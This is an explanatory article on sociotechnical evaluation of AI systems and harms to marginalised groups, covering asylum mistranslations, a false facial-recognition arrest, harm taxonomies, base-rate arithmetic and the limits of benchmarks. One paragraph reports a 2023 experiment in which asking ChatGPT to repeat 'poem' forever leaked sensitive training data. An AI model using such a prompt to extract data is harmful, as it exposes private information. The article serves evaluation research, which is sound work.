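# Sociotechnical evaluation of AI systems: finding harms to marginalised groups that depend on how a system is used

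## What sociotechnical evaluation is and which harms it looks for

Sociotechnical evaluation means testing an AI system together with its users, the institution that runs it and the people it affects. An engineer testing a translation program compares its output with a good translation, while a sociotechnical evaluator also asks who will read the translation and what they will decide based on it.

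In Spanish, *mi jefe* means "my boss", but colloquially it can also mean "my father". Translating it as "my boss" is correct in an email between colleagues. Respond Crisis Translation, in *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, describes an asylum seeker who reported abuse by "mi jefe", meaning her father. An AI translation changed this to her boss, and the US authorities at first denied her asylum. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI failures, describes a similar case in which a refugee from Afghanistan told her interviewers that she had gone through one event alone. An automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and a judge rejected her claim because the two accounts didn't match. Andrew Deck, the journalist who investigated that case, said in PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) that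 such mistakes may seem trivial in everyday use of Google Translate, but that a small inconsistency can put an asylum claim at risk. The two cases show that this harm occurs but not how often, and both come from Respond, which supplies human translators and refuses to use machine translation.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, not the developer that built it. In the asylum cases, the deployer is whoever ran the statement through the program, perhaps a law office or a government agency. Context-dependent harm is harm that an output causes in one deployment but not in another. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare systems outside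 any particular deployment, so a benchmark score alone cannot reveal context-dependent harm.

### Where the word comes from

The word "socio-technical" is older than AI and comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research organisation that began studying British coal mines in 1949. Trist (1981), *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, is an account by one of the institute's founding members. The government had recently nationalised the coal industry, and productivity was not keeping pace with the new machinery. Men were leaving for factory work, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Mechanisation had brought in "longwall" working, in which large numbers of men each did one narrow task and supervisors did all the coordinating.

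Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the institute was training in field research, went back to the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found that one seam, the Haighmoor, was organised differently. Better control of the roof had allowed miners to cut coal on shorter faces. They had used the change to revive a practice from before mechanisation, in which small groups took charge of the whole cycle of work, swapped roles and shifts, and needed very little supervision. Output was high, and accidents and absences were few.

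Comparing different seams gives weak evidence, because the layout of the mine had changed along with the organisation of the work. Better evidence came later from Durham, where the researchers compared two coal faces with the same conditions, equipment and kind of workforce. Self-governing groups of 40 to 50 men worked one of the faces. That face produced 25 per cent more coal at lower cost, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism fell by half. This is one comparison, and the people who reported it had also developed the theory. According to Trist, the National Coal Board neither disputed the results nor acted on them.

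Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the "goodness of fit" between the people and the equipment. The two Durham faces had similar machines, so studying the machines could not have explained the gap. People who apply the word "sociotechnical" to AI make the same claim about harm. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf argue that a technology's performance and consequences come from the "real-world interplay" of technical design and social dynamics. They see this approach as a complement to technical testing, since someone still has to check that the code works. They also argue that developers remain responsible for a system after it is deployed.

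Chen and Metcalf complain that people use the word "sociotechnical" loosely. Official policy sometimes leaves it undefined, and some technologists arguably use it to dismiss social problems they would rather not deal with. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) go further, calling the terminology "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Their preliminary literature review finds that some authors borrow the word to make a technical product look legitimate, others change how they build and test, and a third group uses it mainly to criticise existing power relations.

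The complaint is fair. Readers can roughly check whether an evaluation is sociotechnical by asking whether any of its findings would change if a different institution used the same software. If none would, the evaluators tested only the software.

### Who counts as marginalised

Much of the research on these harms concerns marginalised groups. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, uses the term for communities that face structural forms of social exclusion. For planning a test, a more practical definition is people who have less power than others to avoid, contest or recover from a wrong decision.

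European law contains much the same idea. Article 7 of the AI Act lists factors for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk. They include whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome, whether the deployer has much more power than they do, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome.

The case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, shows what can happen to people who lack such power. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) sets out her side of a lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives. Facial recognition software linked a photograph on a fake identity card to her social media picture. Police arrested her in July 2025 for bank thefts in a state that, by her account, she had never visited. She could not pay the $100,000 bond. She was released on Christmas Eve, after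 she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She then learned that she had lost her home and her car. The false match was not the only reason she was held for six months, because the Tennessee authorities held her for part of that time over alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct.

If the software had matched a person with savings and ready access to a lawyer, that person could have posted the bond within days, gathered the same bank records from home and kept paying the rent. The software's output and error would have been the same, and each case would count as one false match in a test of the software. Lipps's earlier record also made things worse, and no test of face matching could detect that effect.

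Power in this sense depends on the decision being made. A surgeon who flees to a country whose language she does not speak may have money and education but still be unable to spot a wrong pronoun in her asylum statement. An evaluator therefore has to work out who has little power in each deployment, rather than copy a list of groups from another study.

People also belong to several groups at once, and the combination can cause distinct harms. Researchers call this intersectionality. Shelby and colleagues give the example of an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. The stereotype concerns Black women in particular, so a study of women in general or of Black people in general could easily miss it.

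Averages can hide such a pattern completely. Suppose a system errs on 10 per cent of Black women and white men, and on 2 per cent of Black men and white women. If the four groups are equal in size, the error rate is 6 per cent for women, for men, for Black people and for white people. A tester who compares results by sex alone and by race alone finds no difference, although some people face five times the error rate of others.

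### Five types of harm

An evaluator who looks only for wrong decisions will miss many harms. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 sources and sorted the harms described in them into five types. The examples below come from their review.

| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a group | Advertisers target housing advertisements by race, which leaves minority households fewer homes to rent or buy |
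| Representational | Outputs repeat beliefs that place some groups below others | Searches for Black-identifying first names bring up advertisements with the word "arrest" more often than searches for white-identifying names |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's privacy, health or control over their life | After a break-up, a woman's air conditioning cuts out as she drives, and she discovers a second person on her car's app |
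| Social system | Damage spreads through politics, culture, the economy or the environment | Bots spread propaganda and create the illusion that many people agree |

The types overlap, as Shelby and colleagues acknowledge, and one can lead to another. Poor speech recognition is a nuisance on a telephone, but in software that screens video job applications it can prevent somebody from getting the job, which makes it an allocative harm as well. In the asylum cases, a bad translation can similarly lead to a refusal of protection.

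The harms also differ in how easily a deployer can see them. A benefits office records the claims it refuses, so an analyst can at least begin to count allocative harms. Nobody at the office records when a claimant changes how she speaks so that the telephone system will understand her. Shelby and colleagues count that extra effort as a harm. Their evidence is largely what speakers said about their own experience, so interviews are the natural way to find it.

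The list has gaps because Shelby and colleagues drew on academic literature, most of it Eurocentric, and left out the work of community campaigners. They also warn that a ready-made taxonomy can limit what its users imagine, so the list is better used to prompt ideas than as a form to complete.

### Three layers of testing

Evaluators who know which harms to look for must still decide where to look. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings than the last. Their reasoning comes from safety engineering, where engineers once assessed each component for its own failures and added up the results. That method fails when software and people have a lot of freedom in how they interact.

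The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, such as training data, filters and outputs. Tests at this layer can detect factual errors, stereotyped images or worse performance when somebody writes in another language. For a translation program, a tester could measure how often it mistranslates colloquial family words. The result indicates where harm is likely, but not whether anyone will be harmed.

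At the human interaction layer, the evaluator studies people using the system, if possible where they normally use it. This can show whether the system works better for some users than for others. It can also detect over-reliance, which means accepting an output without the checking that the task requires. To test for over-reliance on translation, an evaluator could give asylum officers translated statements with planted errors and count how many errors they question. An officer who reads only English is unlikely to notice that *mi jefe* has been mistranslated, because "abuse by my boss" makes sense in English. Some effects appear only after long use, so a single laboratory session may miss them.

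Systemic impact is the widest layer and covers institutions, the economy and the natural environment. Some harms are too small to notice in a single interaction but become visible across thousands. Others arise only at scale, such as when many organisations depend on the same model and their work becomes more alike. An evaluator of the translation program might compare asylum decisions across languages before and after an agency stopped paying human translators, but the results would be hard to interpret because laws, judges and the mix of applicants also change over that period. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that systemic effects are often hard to assess, and that before deployment an evaluator may have only forecasts and experience with comparable technologies as evidence.

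A single risk can show up at all three layers, and the main example is misinformation. A capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. Finding out whether readers believe them requires a study of readers, because belief depends on factors such as labelling. The effect on public trust depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts. The layers have no fixed order, and different teams can work on them at the same time.

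Weidinger and colleagues surveyed evaluations published up to October 2023 and found that most tested the capability layer, while tests at the other two layers were rare. The survey covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and they wrote their framework for the same systems. They say the framework "may also be applicable to other types of AI", which would include risk scores and fraud detectors. That seems reasonable, because nothing in the three layers depends on the kind of output, and the field studies they cite from a hospital and from police units dealt with predictive systems.

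### Counting errors

For a system that flags people or cases, much of the evidence at the capability layer consists of counts of right and wrong flags. A hypothetical tool, for example, scores each benefit claim from 0 to 1 for suspected fraud and flags claims that score above a threshold. The base rate is the share of all claims that are actually fraudulent. A flagged claim is a true positive if it is fraudulent and a false positive if it is honest. An unflagged claim is a false negative if it is fraudulent and a true negative if it is honest. The table shows the tool's results for 10,000 claims in three situations.

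| Base rate | Threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 9,310 | 75% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 9,702 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 800 | 200 | 450 | 8,550 | 36% |

In the first row, the tool flags 490 of the 9,800 honest claims, a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Yet three out of four flags fall on honest people, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1 and even a small fraction of them is a large number. People often confuse the share of honest claims that are flagged with the share of flags that fall on honest people. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 5 per cent rate to an office whose investigators will find that most of the flagged claims are honest.

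The third row shows the same tool at the same threshold in an office where fraud is five times as common. It still catches 80 per cent of the fraud and flags 5 per cent of the honest claims, but now only about a third of its flags are wrong. A deployer therefore cannot apply another deployer's experience to its own office without knowing both base rates. The base rate is itself uncertain, since nobody has a full list of undetected frauds.

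Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first office means 392 fewer honest claimants are flagged, but 60 more fraudulent claims get through. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the office does with a flag. If a clerk phones to ask for a missing payslip, a wrongly flagged claimant loses a few minutes. If the office stops payments before investigating, some of the 490 honest claimants in the first row will miss their rent.

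## Why a benchmark score cannot settle whether a system harms people

People who buy or regulate an AI system usually want to know whether it will hurt anybody once an office starts using it. The argument that a benchmark score cannot tell them has four steps:

1. Whether an output harms someone depends on the model, the people who use it, the population they apply it to and the action that follows.
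2. A benchmark holds these surroundings fixed or leaves them out.
3. Two deployments can therefore have equal scores and do unequal harm.
4. The extra harm falls mostly on the groups that test data and design teams represent least.

All four need some qualification. The claim about groups needs the most, because logic alone cannot support it.

### Equal scores, unequal harm

Whether text is harmful can depend on what appears with it. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people.

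Some outputs are harmful in almost any setting. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever and received several megabytes of sensitive training data. A leaked home address is dangerous whichever product leaks it, so a test that provokes such a leak reveals a real hazard. A benchmark can therefore settle more about whether a system is harmful when more of the system's risk comes from outputs like these.

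Benchmarks also differ in how much they leave out. A benefits office could build a test set from its own old claims, in the proportions it receives them, so that the test represents its claimants. Even that test would cover only which claims the system flags, because old claims can't show how a clerk would respond to those flags.

On a benchmark, the hypothetical fraud tool would flag 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 claims in three settings: a test set that is half fraud, which a developer might assemble to have plenty of both kinds of claim, and two benefits offices.

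| Where the tool runs | Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Share of all claims sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 87.5% |
| Office A | 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 93.5% |
| Office B | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 94.9% |

The last two columns show that as fraud becomes rarer, the tool sorts more claims correctly overall, but a smaller share of its flags is right. A program that never flagged anything would sort 99 per cent of Office B's claims correctly.

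The tool can do far more harm in Office A than in Office B, even though the table shows that its flags are right far more often in Office A. Suppose Office A stops each flagged claimant's payments for four weeks and investigates, while Office B has a clerk phone each one for ten minutes. Office A then withholds 1,800 weeks of benefit from 450 honest people, while Office B takes about 80 hours in total from 495 honest people.

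A formula shows how little of this a benchmark can supply. The total harm from errors is roughly

H = N × [(1 − p) × f × h + p × (1 − t) × m]

where N is the number of claims, p the base rate, f the false positive rate and t the share of fraud that the tool catches. The average harm to an honest claimant with a wrong flag is h, and m is the average harm from a missed fraud. A benchmark estimates f and t, and the other four numbers belong to the office. A developer could publish a score that included them, but only after studying the office. The example is also generous to the benchmark, because it assumes that f and t stay the same everywhere. If Office B's claimants fill in forms differently from the people in the test set, those rates will change too.

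### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that computer scientists are trained to consider a program's inputs and outputs and ignore its surroundings. Researchers who wanted fairer software kept this habit and tried to make fairness a property of the software itself. The paper describes five "traps" that result. Its main example is pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates whether a defendant will miss court hearings and a judge then decides on release, bail or detention.

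The "framing trap" is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A vendor may guarantee that its scores treat racial groups alike, but judges follow the scores only some of the time. For example, a tool might recommend detention for 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants. If the judge releases a quarter of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants whom the tool would detain, and follows every other recommendation, the court detains 15 per cent of Black defendants and 10 per cent of white defendants, even though the tool's recommendations treat the two groups alike, as the vendor guaranteed.

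Evaluating a system in context is difficult because context has no natural limit. What happens to a defendant depends on the judge, but also on bail laws, the local jail and the bus service to court, and nobody can test all of it. Selbst and colleagues accept this. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts a fairness guarantee covers. An evaluator could meet that minimum by picking a convenient social element and ignoring the harmful one. A stricter rule would be to keep adding elements as long as the next one could plausibly change the decision to deploy. For the benefits offices, this rule would include how clerks respond to a flag and how long payments are stopped, and probably exclude the history of welfare law.

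People fall into the "portability trap" when they move a tool built for one setting into another. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French-engineered light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how they metered and paid for electricity. Courts can also differ, so a tool that suits one jurisdiction may be unfair in another.

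This argument also applies to context-specific evaluation, because if tools do not carry over between settings, findings may not either. Rates do not carry over. If a study finds that clerks in one office question 30 per cent of flags, the figure for another office is still unknown. But the next evaluator does not have to start from nothing, because the study shows that how often clerks question flags is worth measuring, which saves some of the design work. Benchmark scores have the same limitation, since a score that holds in every laboratory may still not hold in a benefits office.

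The "formalism trap" is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture everything people mean by fairness. Several definitions conflict, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them. When software screens job applications, wrongly rejecting a candidate may end her chances, while wrongly passing her (a false positive) gives the employer a little extra work. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep somebody in jail. The error an evaluator should worry about most therefore depends on the setting. Whether a decision is legal can depend on the reason for it as well as its result. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, while firing her for another reason may be legal, and a count of dismissals would be the same in both cases.

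Installing a tool can also change the institution around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the "ripple effect trap". An evaluation that ends before launch cannot detect these changes. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence, and their response may change once scores become routine. At sentencing, a dangerousness score covers only one of at least seven purposes of punishment, and judges may give less weight to others, such as rehabilitation and deterrence, because they have no score.

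Finally, the "solutionism trap" is a failure to consider that the best answer may involve no new technology. Benchmarks make this easy to forget because they compare systems only with one another, not with the option of buying none. That option has drawbacks too, since the human decisions that the software would replace are often biased.

Selbst and colleagues use examples and earlier studies of technology to show how a fairness guarantee can fail after deployment, but they don't measure how often this happens.

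### When a test measures something else

A benchmark can fail in a more basic way, by not measuring what its name suggests. Researchers call the thing they want to measure a construct, and a measurement is valid to the degree that it captures the construct. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a position paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, applies this standard to the few influential benchmarks that AI researchers treat as milestones towards general ability. Any dataset is a finite collection that particular people gathered for particular reasons, so it cannot represent vision or language in general. Raji and colleagues call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present a dataset as general-purpose, partly because doing so hides the biases in the data. They do not object to tests of a well-defined, limited task.

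A chest X-ray program shows how invalid measurement could endanger a patient. Eriksson and colleagues recount that the program appeared very accurate at detecting collapsed lungs because it had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, which were present in most of the positive training images. Performance dropped by more than 20 per cent when researchers removed the images with drains. The program therefore worked less well for patients who had not yet been treated, and a hospital that used it to decide whose scan to read first could have left them waiting.

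Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wrote in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They argued that scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether a system is ethical before anyone has established that it does its job or brings any benefit. It therefore makes sense to check whether a system works before studying its fairness in detail. If a fraud tool cannot tell fraud from honest mistakes, the office has no reason to use it, so nobody needs a long study of how fairly it distributes its errors.

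The complaint partly supports benchmarks, since a simple test on realistic cases would expose many products that do not work. But the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some functional failures appear only in real use, or take a different form there, so even an informative test of the model is not enough. AI models have improved a great deal since 2022 and can now easily do some tasks that older systems failed at. This removes some failures, but a deployer can still use a capable model for the wrong task.

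### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are practical because they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. A developer can run one many times while building a model to see whether the latest change made things worse, and can compare the result with a competitor's. Field studies can do none of this quickly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) quotes one developer who said that designing new frameworks for social impact was "incredibly time consuming".

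In practice, benchmarks are less repeatable than they could be. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. No more than ten had results from repeated runs or a report of statistical significance. Small differences in a question's wording or format can change a score, so two published scores may not be comparable. Researchers can fix these problems by publishing their code and running tests several times.

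Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak validity, commercial incentives and gaming. They also cite a comparison of medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI for. Most of the benchmarks did not address those needs, and the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently had no benchmark.

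The number 110 is weak evidence of how common these faults are, because the reviewers started from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, followed citations outward, and kept publications whose main subject was criticism of benchmarks. They left out most papers that only introduce or use one. They conclude that benchmarks cannot be the only or main source of the assurances about safety and capability that policymakers want. This matters because the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in testing accuracy and in identifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

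A sensible deployer would use benchmarks to screen products. If a translation program often mistranslates family words in a test, an asylum office has enough reason to reject it. A good result justifies going on to study the office and its applicants. How extensive that study should be depends on what the office does with an output. Office B might reasonably settle for a few weeks of checking its phone calls, but Office A needs much more evidence before it stops anyone's income.

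### Whom the tests leave out

A group that makes up a small part of the test data has little effect on the average. If 5 per cent of the people in a test set face an error rate of 20 per cent and everyone else faces 4 per cent, the overall error rate is 4.8 per cent. The small group's error rate is five times that of everyone else, but it raises the overall rate by less than one percentage point. Test sets are often unbalanced in this way. ImageNet, a set of photographs that became a standard test of image recognition, draws heavily on Western countries.

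Reporting results for each group could reveal such differences, but most tests of bias cover few groups. In their survey, Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, and 17 per cent of these tested for links between binary gender and occupation. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search by two months, to mid-December 2023, and counted 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23 per cent of them on gender and occupation. The two percentages come from different searches, so they do not show a trend. Disability, age, religion, nationality and social class received little attention in both counts. The later search covered only publications in English and may have missed work on other groups.

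Gender and occupation became so prominent in bias testing partly because researchers reused old tests. Winogender and WinoBias test whether a program can work out which person a pronoun refers to. They can also reveal that a program connects "she" with the nurse more readily than with the doctor. Developers later adopted the two tests as general measures of social bias in large language models, and the same approach spread to image generators. Rauh and colleagues point out that a test suitably narrow for pronouns became the standard for a much broader problem.

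Developers also publish little about the tests they do run. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The researchers scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and the working conditions of people who label data. A vague mention earned 1, and an account detailed enough to interpret earned 3. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for the outside evaluations.

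Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They scored a release report 0 on any subject it skipped, whereas they included outside studies because those studies evaluated the subject. The decline over time is harder to explain this way. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its most recent one. One commercial developer said in an interview that bias was not a priority: "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." But the decline has not been steady. For the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025, bias reporting averaged 1.09, its highest level since early 2023.

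These scores measure how fully developers describe a test, so a thorough account of a bad test would earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects that depend on deployment, because developers of general-purpose models often know little about where others will use their models. Even perfect scores would not show what happens to claimants in Office A.

Knowing which tests are missing does not tell us who is harmed. There is direct evidence of harm to some groups, such as Black speakers, for whom speech recognition works less well. But people can also be harmed because a dataset contains too much about them. If an office has investigated migrants more often than other claimants, migrants will be overrepresented in its records of proven fraud, and a tool that learns from those records may flag them more often. Rauh and colleagues note that some communities do not want to be included in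 evaluations at all, because inclusion can mean surveillance.

Harm from an AI system tends to fall more heavily on people with little power to avoid or contest its decisions. Test data often underrepresent these people, but an evaluator who looks only for underrepresented groups will miss some of those at risk.

Both repository counts depend on a taxonomy of harms, which can also mislead. In *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object that such lists steer attention towards harms that developers can test on a model alone, and make the listed harms look comparable. A developer who finds that a model works badly in an Indigenous language might collect more recordings of it. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their cultural knowledge than about gaining access to language technology, so improving the score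 for unequal performance could wrong the people the developer meant to help. Berman and colleagues argue that the community should decide which matters more.

Berman and colleagues consider predictions about social effects "difficult and unverifiable" because these effects depend so much on the setting, and they would put effort into governance and monitoring before evaluation. But "unverifiable" is too strong for narrow predictions. If an evaluator predicts that stopped payments will leave some honest claimants behind on their rent, the office can check by asking those claimants. Berman and colleagues also accept that taxonomies can be useful to a governing body that represents the people affected, though they leave open how to set up such a body.

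### Whether numbers are the wrong tool

People who call benchmarks insufficient are asking for more evidence, but some critics seem to hold the stronger view that no one should measure harm or fairness. They have reason for concern. As Rauh and colleagues warn, a test that sorts people into fixed categories of ethnicity or gender can reinforce those categories even though they are fluid or disputed, and collecting such data can put people at risk.

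The stronger view is weakened by its own evidence, which came from counting errors. Researchers found the gap in speech recognition by counting wrong words, and *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of face-analysis software, exposed the software's worst failures by counting errors separately by sex and skin type. Without those counts, a company could have dismissed each complaint as bad luck. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to ask whose problem a given definition of fairness solves, but they do not reject mathematics. Researchers can also collect some useful numbers without defining fairness, such as how many honest claimants lost a month's income.

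Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, try to build the context into the measurement. They want evaluators to spell out what they mean by unfairness before choosing a metric, by answering three questions. What benefit or harm is at stake? Which characteristics should make no difference to it? Which characteristics justify a difference? They write the resulting standard as

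F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d)

Here F is the distribution of the benefit or harm, s and s′ are two groups that differ only in characteristics that should not matter, and d is a set of characteristics that should matter. The equation requires people with the same d to face the same distribution of benefit or harm, whichever group they belong to.

Truong and colleagues adapted the standard for generative AI from work on predictive systems, and it also suits the fraud tool. The harm might be weeks without payment after a wrong flag, s might be a claimant's first language, and d might be whether she sent all the required documents. Among honest claimants with complete documents, speakers of every language should then face the same distribution of weeks without payment. An evaluator needs the office's payment records to check this, because the tool's output shows only whom it flagged.

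The choice of d is open to dispute. If the office publishes its forms in only one language, some claimants may be missing documents because of their first language. Comparing only people with equally complete files would then hide part of the harm. The equation cannot show whether this has happened, and claimants and caseworkers are more likely than a statistician to know.

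## Describing the deployment with the people it will affect

Claimants and caseworkers know things an evaluator needs before choosing any measure, so the evaluator should first work with them to write down how the office will use the system. The description should cover what the decision is, who sees the output, what they may do with it, who the system can flag, what follows a flag, and how someone can contest it. The table gives these details for Office A, the hypothetical benefits office that stops payments for four weeks when its fraud tool flags a claim.

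| Question | The manager's answer | What caseworkers and claimants add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision? | Whether to investigate a claim | Payments stop before anyone investigates, so the decision is whether to withhold income |
| Who sees the output? | The caseworker | The caseworker sees a flag but neither the score nor the reason for it |
| What may they do with it? | Confirm or clear it | Clearing a flag takes a written explanation, while confirming it takes one click |
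| Whom can the tool flag? | Anyone who claims | A claimant's partner and children lose income too |
| What follows a flag? | A four-week stop and a letter | The letter is in English only, and some people learn of the stop when their rent payment fails |
| How can someone contest it? | By telephone | The line is often busy, and payments stay stopped during the appeal |

An evaluator who relied on the manager would probably study the tool's accuracy and miss that a flag is easier to confirm than to clear. She can fill in the last column by watching caseworkers deal with a few flags, reading the letter, ringing the appeals line and talking to people whose payments the office has stopped. If the tool is not yet running, she can ask the same people about the checks it would replace.

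A flag also does little good if nobody can act on it. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two tools in a large national school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, and the other looks for early learning difficulties in recordings of their reading. Both were technically promising but stalled before wider use because the institution was not ready for them. For the reading tool, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, precautions against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referring the child to help. Legara and colleagues recommend using gaps like these to decide between no deployment, a pilot only and wider use. They derived this framework from the same two projects they use to illustrate it, so its value elsewhere is unproven, but its questions take little effort to ask. Office A could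 start by asking whether a caseworker really has the authority to overrule the tool.

### Drawing the boundary

The evaluator must also decide how much of the surroundings to include. She can ask whether the next element could change the decision to deploy. She can also use a rule from safety engineering that *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies to AI. Under this rule, the boundary encloses whatever the people responsible can control. For example, a company repairing a roof can put a fence around that roof but not around the neighbour's.

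The engineers' method counts an eviction as a loss even though landlords are outside Office A's control and therefore outside the boundary, so this rule favours the deployer less than it seems to. A loss is damage to something people value, wherever it happens, and a hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss. Here the hazard is that the office withholds an honest claimant's money when rent is due, and the office can control that. An evaluator who lists the losses before drawing the boundary will therefore still consider the eviction.

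Rismani and colleagues studied a program that developers in the Netherlands are designing to warn doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An audit that covered only the program could find acceptable accuracy and still miss wrong diagnoses by doctors who misread or overtrust its alerts. The hospital's rules also matter, because the program only advises doctors if they may ignore its alerts, but effectively controls them if they must follow the alerts.

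An evaluation that considers only errors misses harm from systems that work as intended. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), a Data & Society report on impact assessment, gives the example of facial recognition, which can discourage people from assembling in public even when it identifies everyone correctly.

### Turning concerns into measures and test cases

People describe their worries in everyday words, which an evaluator cannot test directly. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to turn those worries into named and defined constructs. The evaluation team collects documents, talks to the people involved and groups their concerns under these constructs. It then works out how the system could cause each effect and what evidence would reveal it. The resulting "Context Brief" also separates questions that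 a test on a computer can answer from those that require watching the system in use.

One hypothetical example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. One concern is that employees will rely on the tool and lose their skills, which the evaluation defines as the construct "over-reliance". The suspected cause is that recruiters who are short of time accept the top-ranked applicants. To check this, an evaluator needs to know how often recruiters override the ranking, whether they move applicants up or down, and whether anyone records the changes. Testing the ranking software alone can't provide this information.

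The example also shows how the process can leave out the people most affected. The planned interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. The sample brief does not list applicants as stakeholders, although an accompanying table names them as an affected group. The concerns include who benefits from the system and who faces new risks, and rejected applicants could say a lot about that.

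In Office A, a claimant might complain that the office stopped her money and nobody picked up the phone. An evaluator could describe this as "time without income while contesting a flag", and measure the number of days before an honest claimant's payments resume and the share of calls that go unanswered. "Service quality" is further from the complaint, and could lead the evaluator to send out a satisfaction survey instead. Claimants should check the description before anyone collects data, because a poor one can leave their complaint unmeasured.

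The evaluator then needs cases to try. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the US standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University. The method uses a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, expected impacts, and measures of performance. Discussions with 17 experts from US financial services produced six use cases, including filing reports on suspicious transactions.

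A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three stages. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions, then added users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a short story and an objective for the tester. Researchers checked the output after each stage so they could remove an unrealistic title before the model built a scenario on it.

The method is quick, but the use cases reflect the outlook of the people who supply them. All six concerned firms' internal work, and the experts tended to choose them for gains in productivity or efficiency. The worksheet has a place for indirect users such as loan applicants, but the experts came from the industry. Choong and colleagues also have a checklist for judging whether a scenario is ready to use, but they have not yet tested it with experts.

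Office A could instead start with cases supplied by claimants. For example, the tool might flag a cleaner's claim because she is paid every Friday and her income looks unusually high in a month with five Fridays. The tester wants to know whether the caseworker notices the fifth payday. A language model can then vary the job, the month and the paperwork.

### Finding out how it could go wrong

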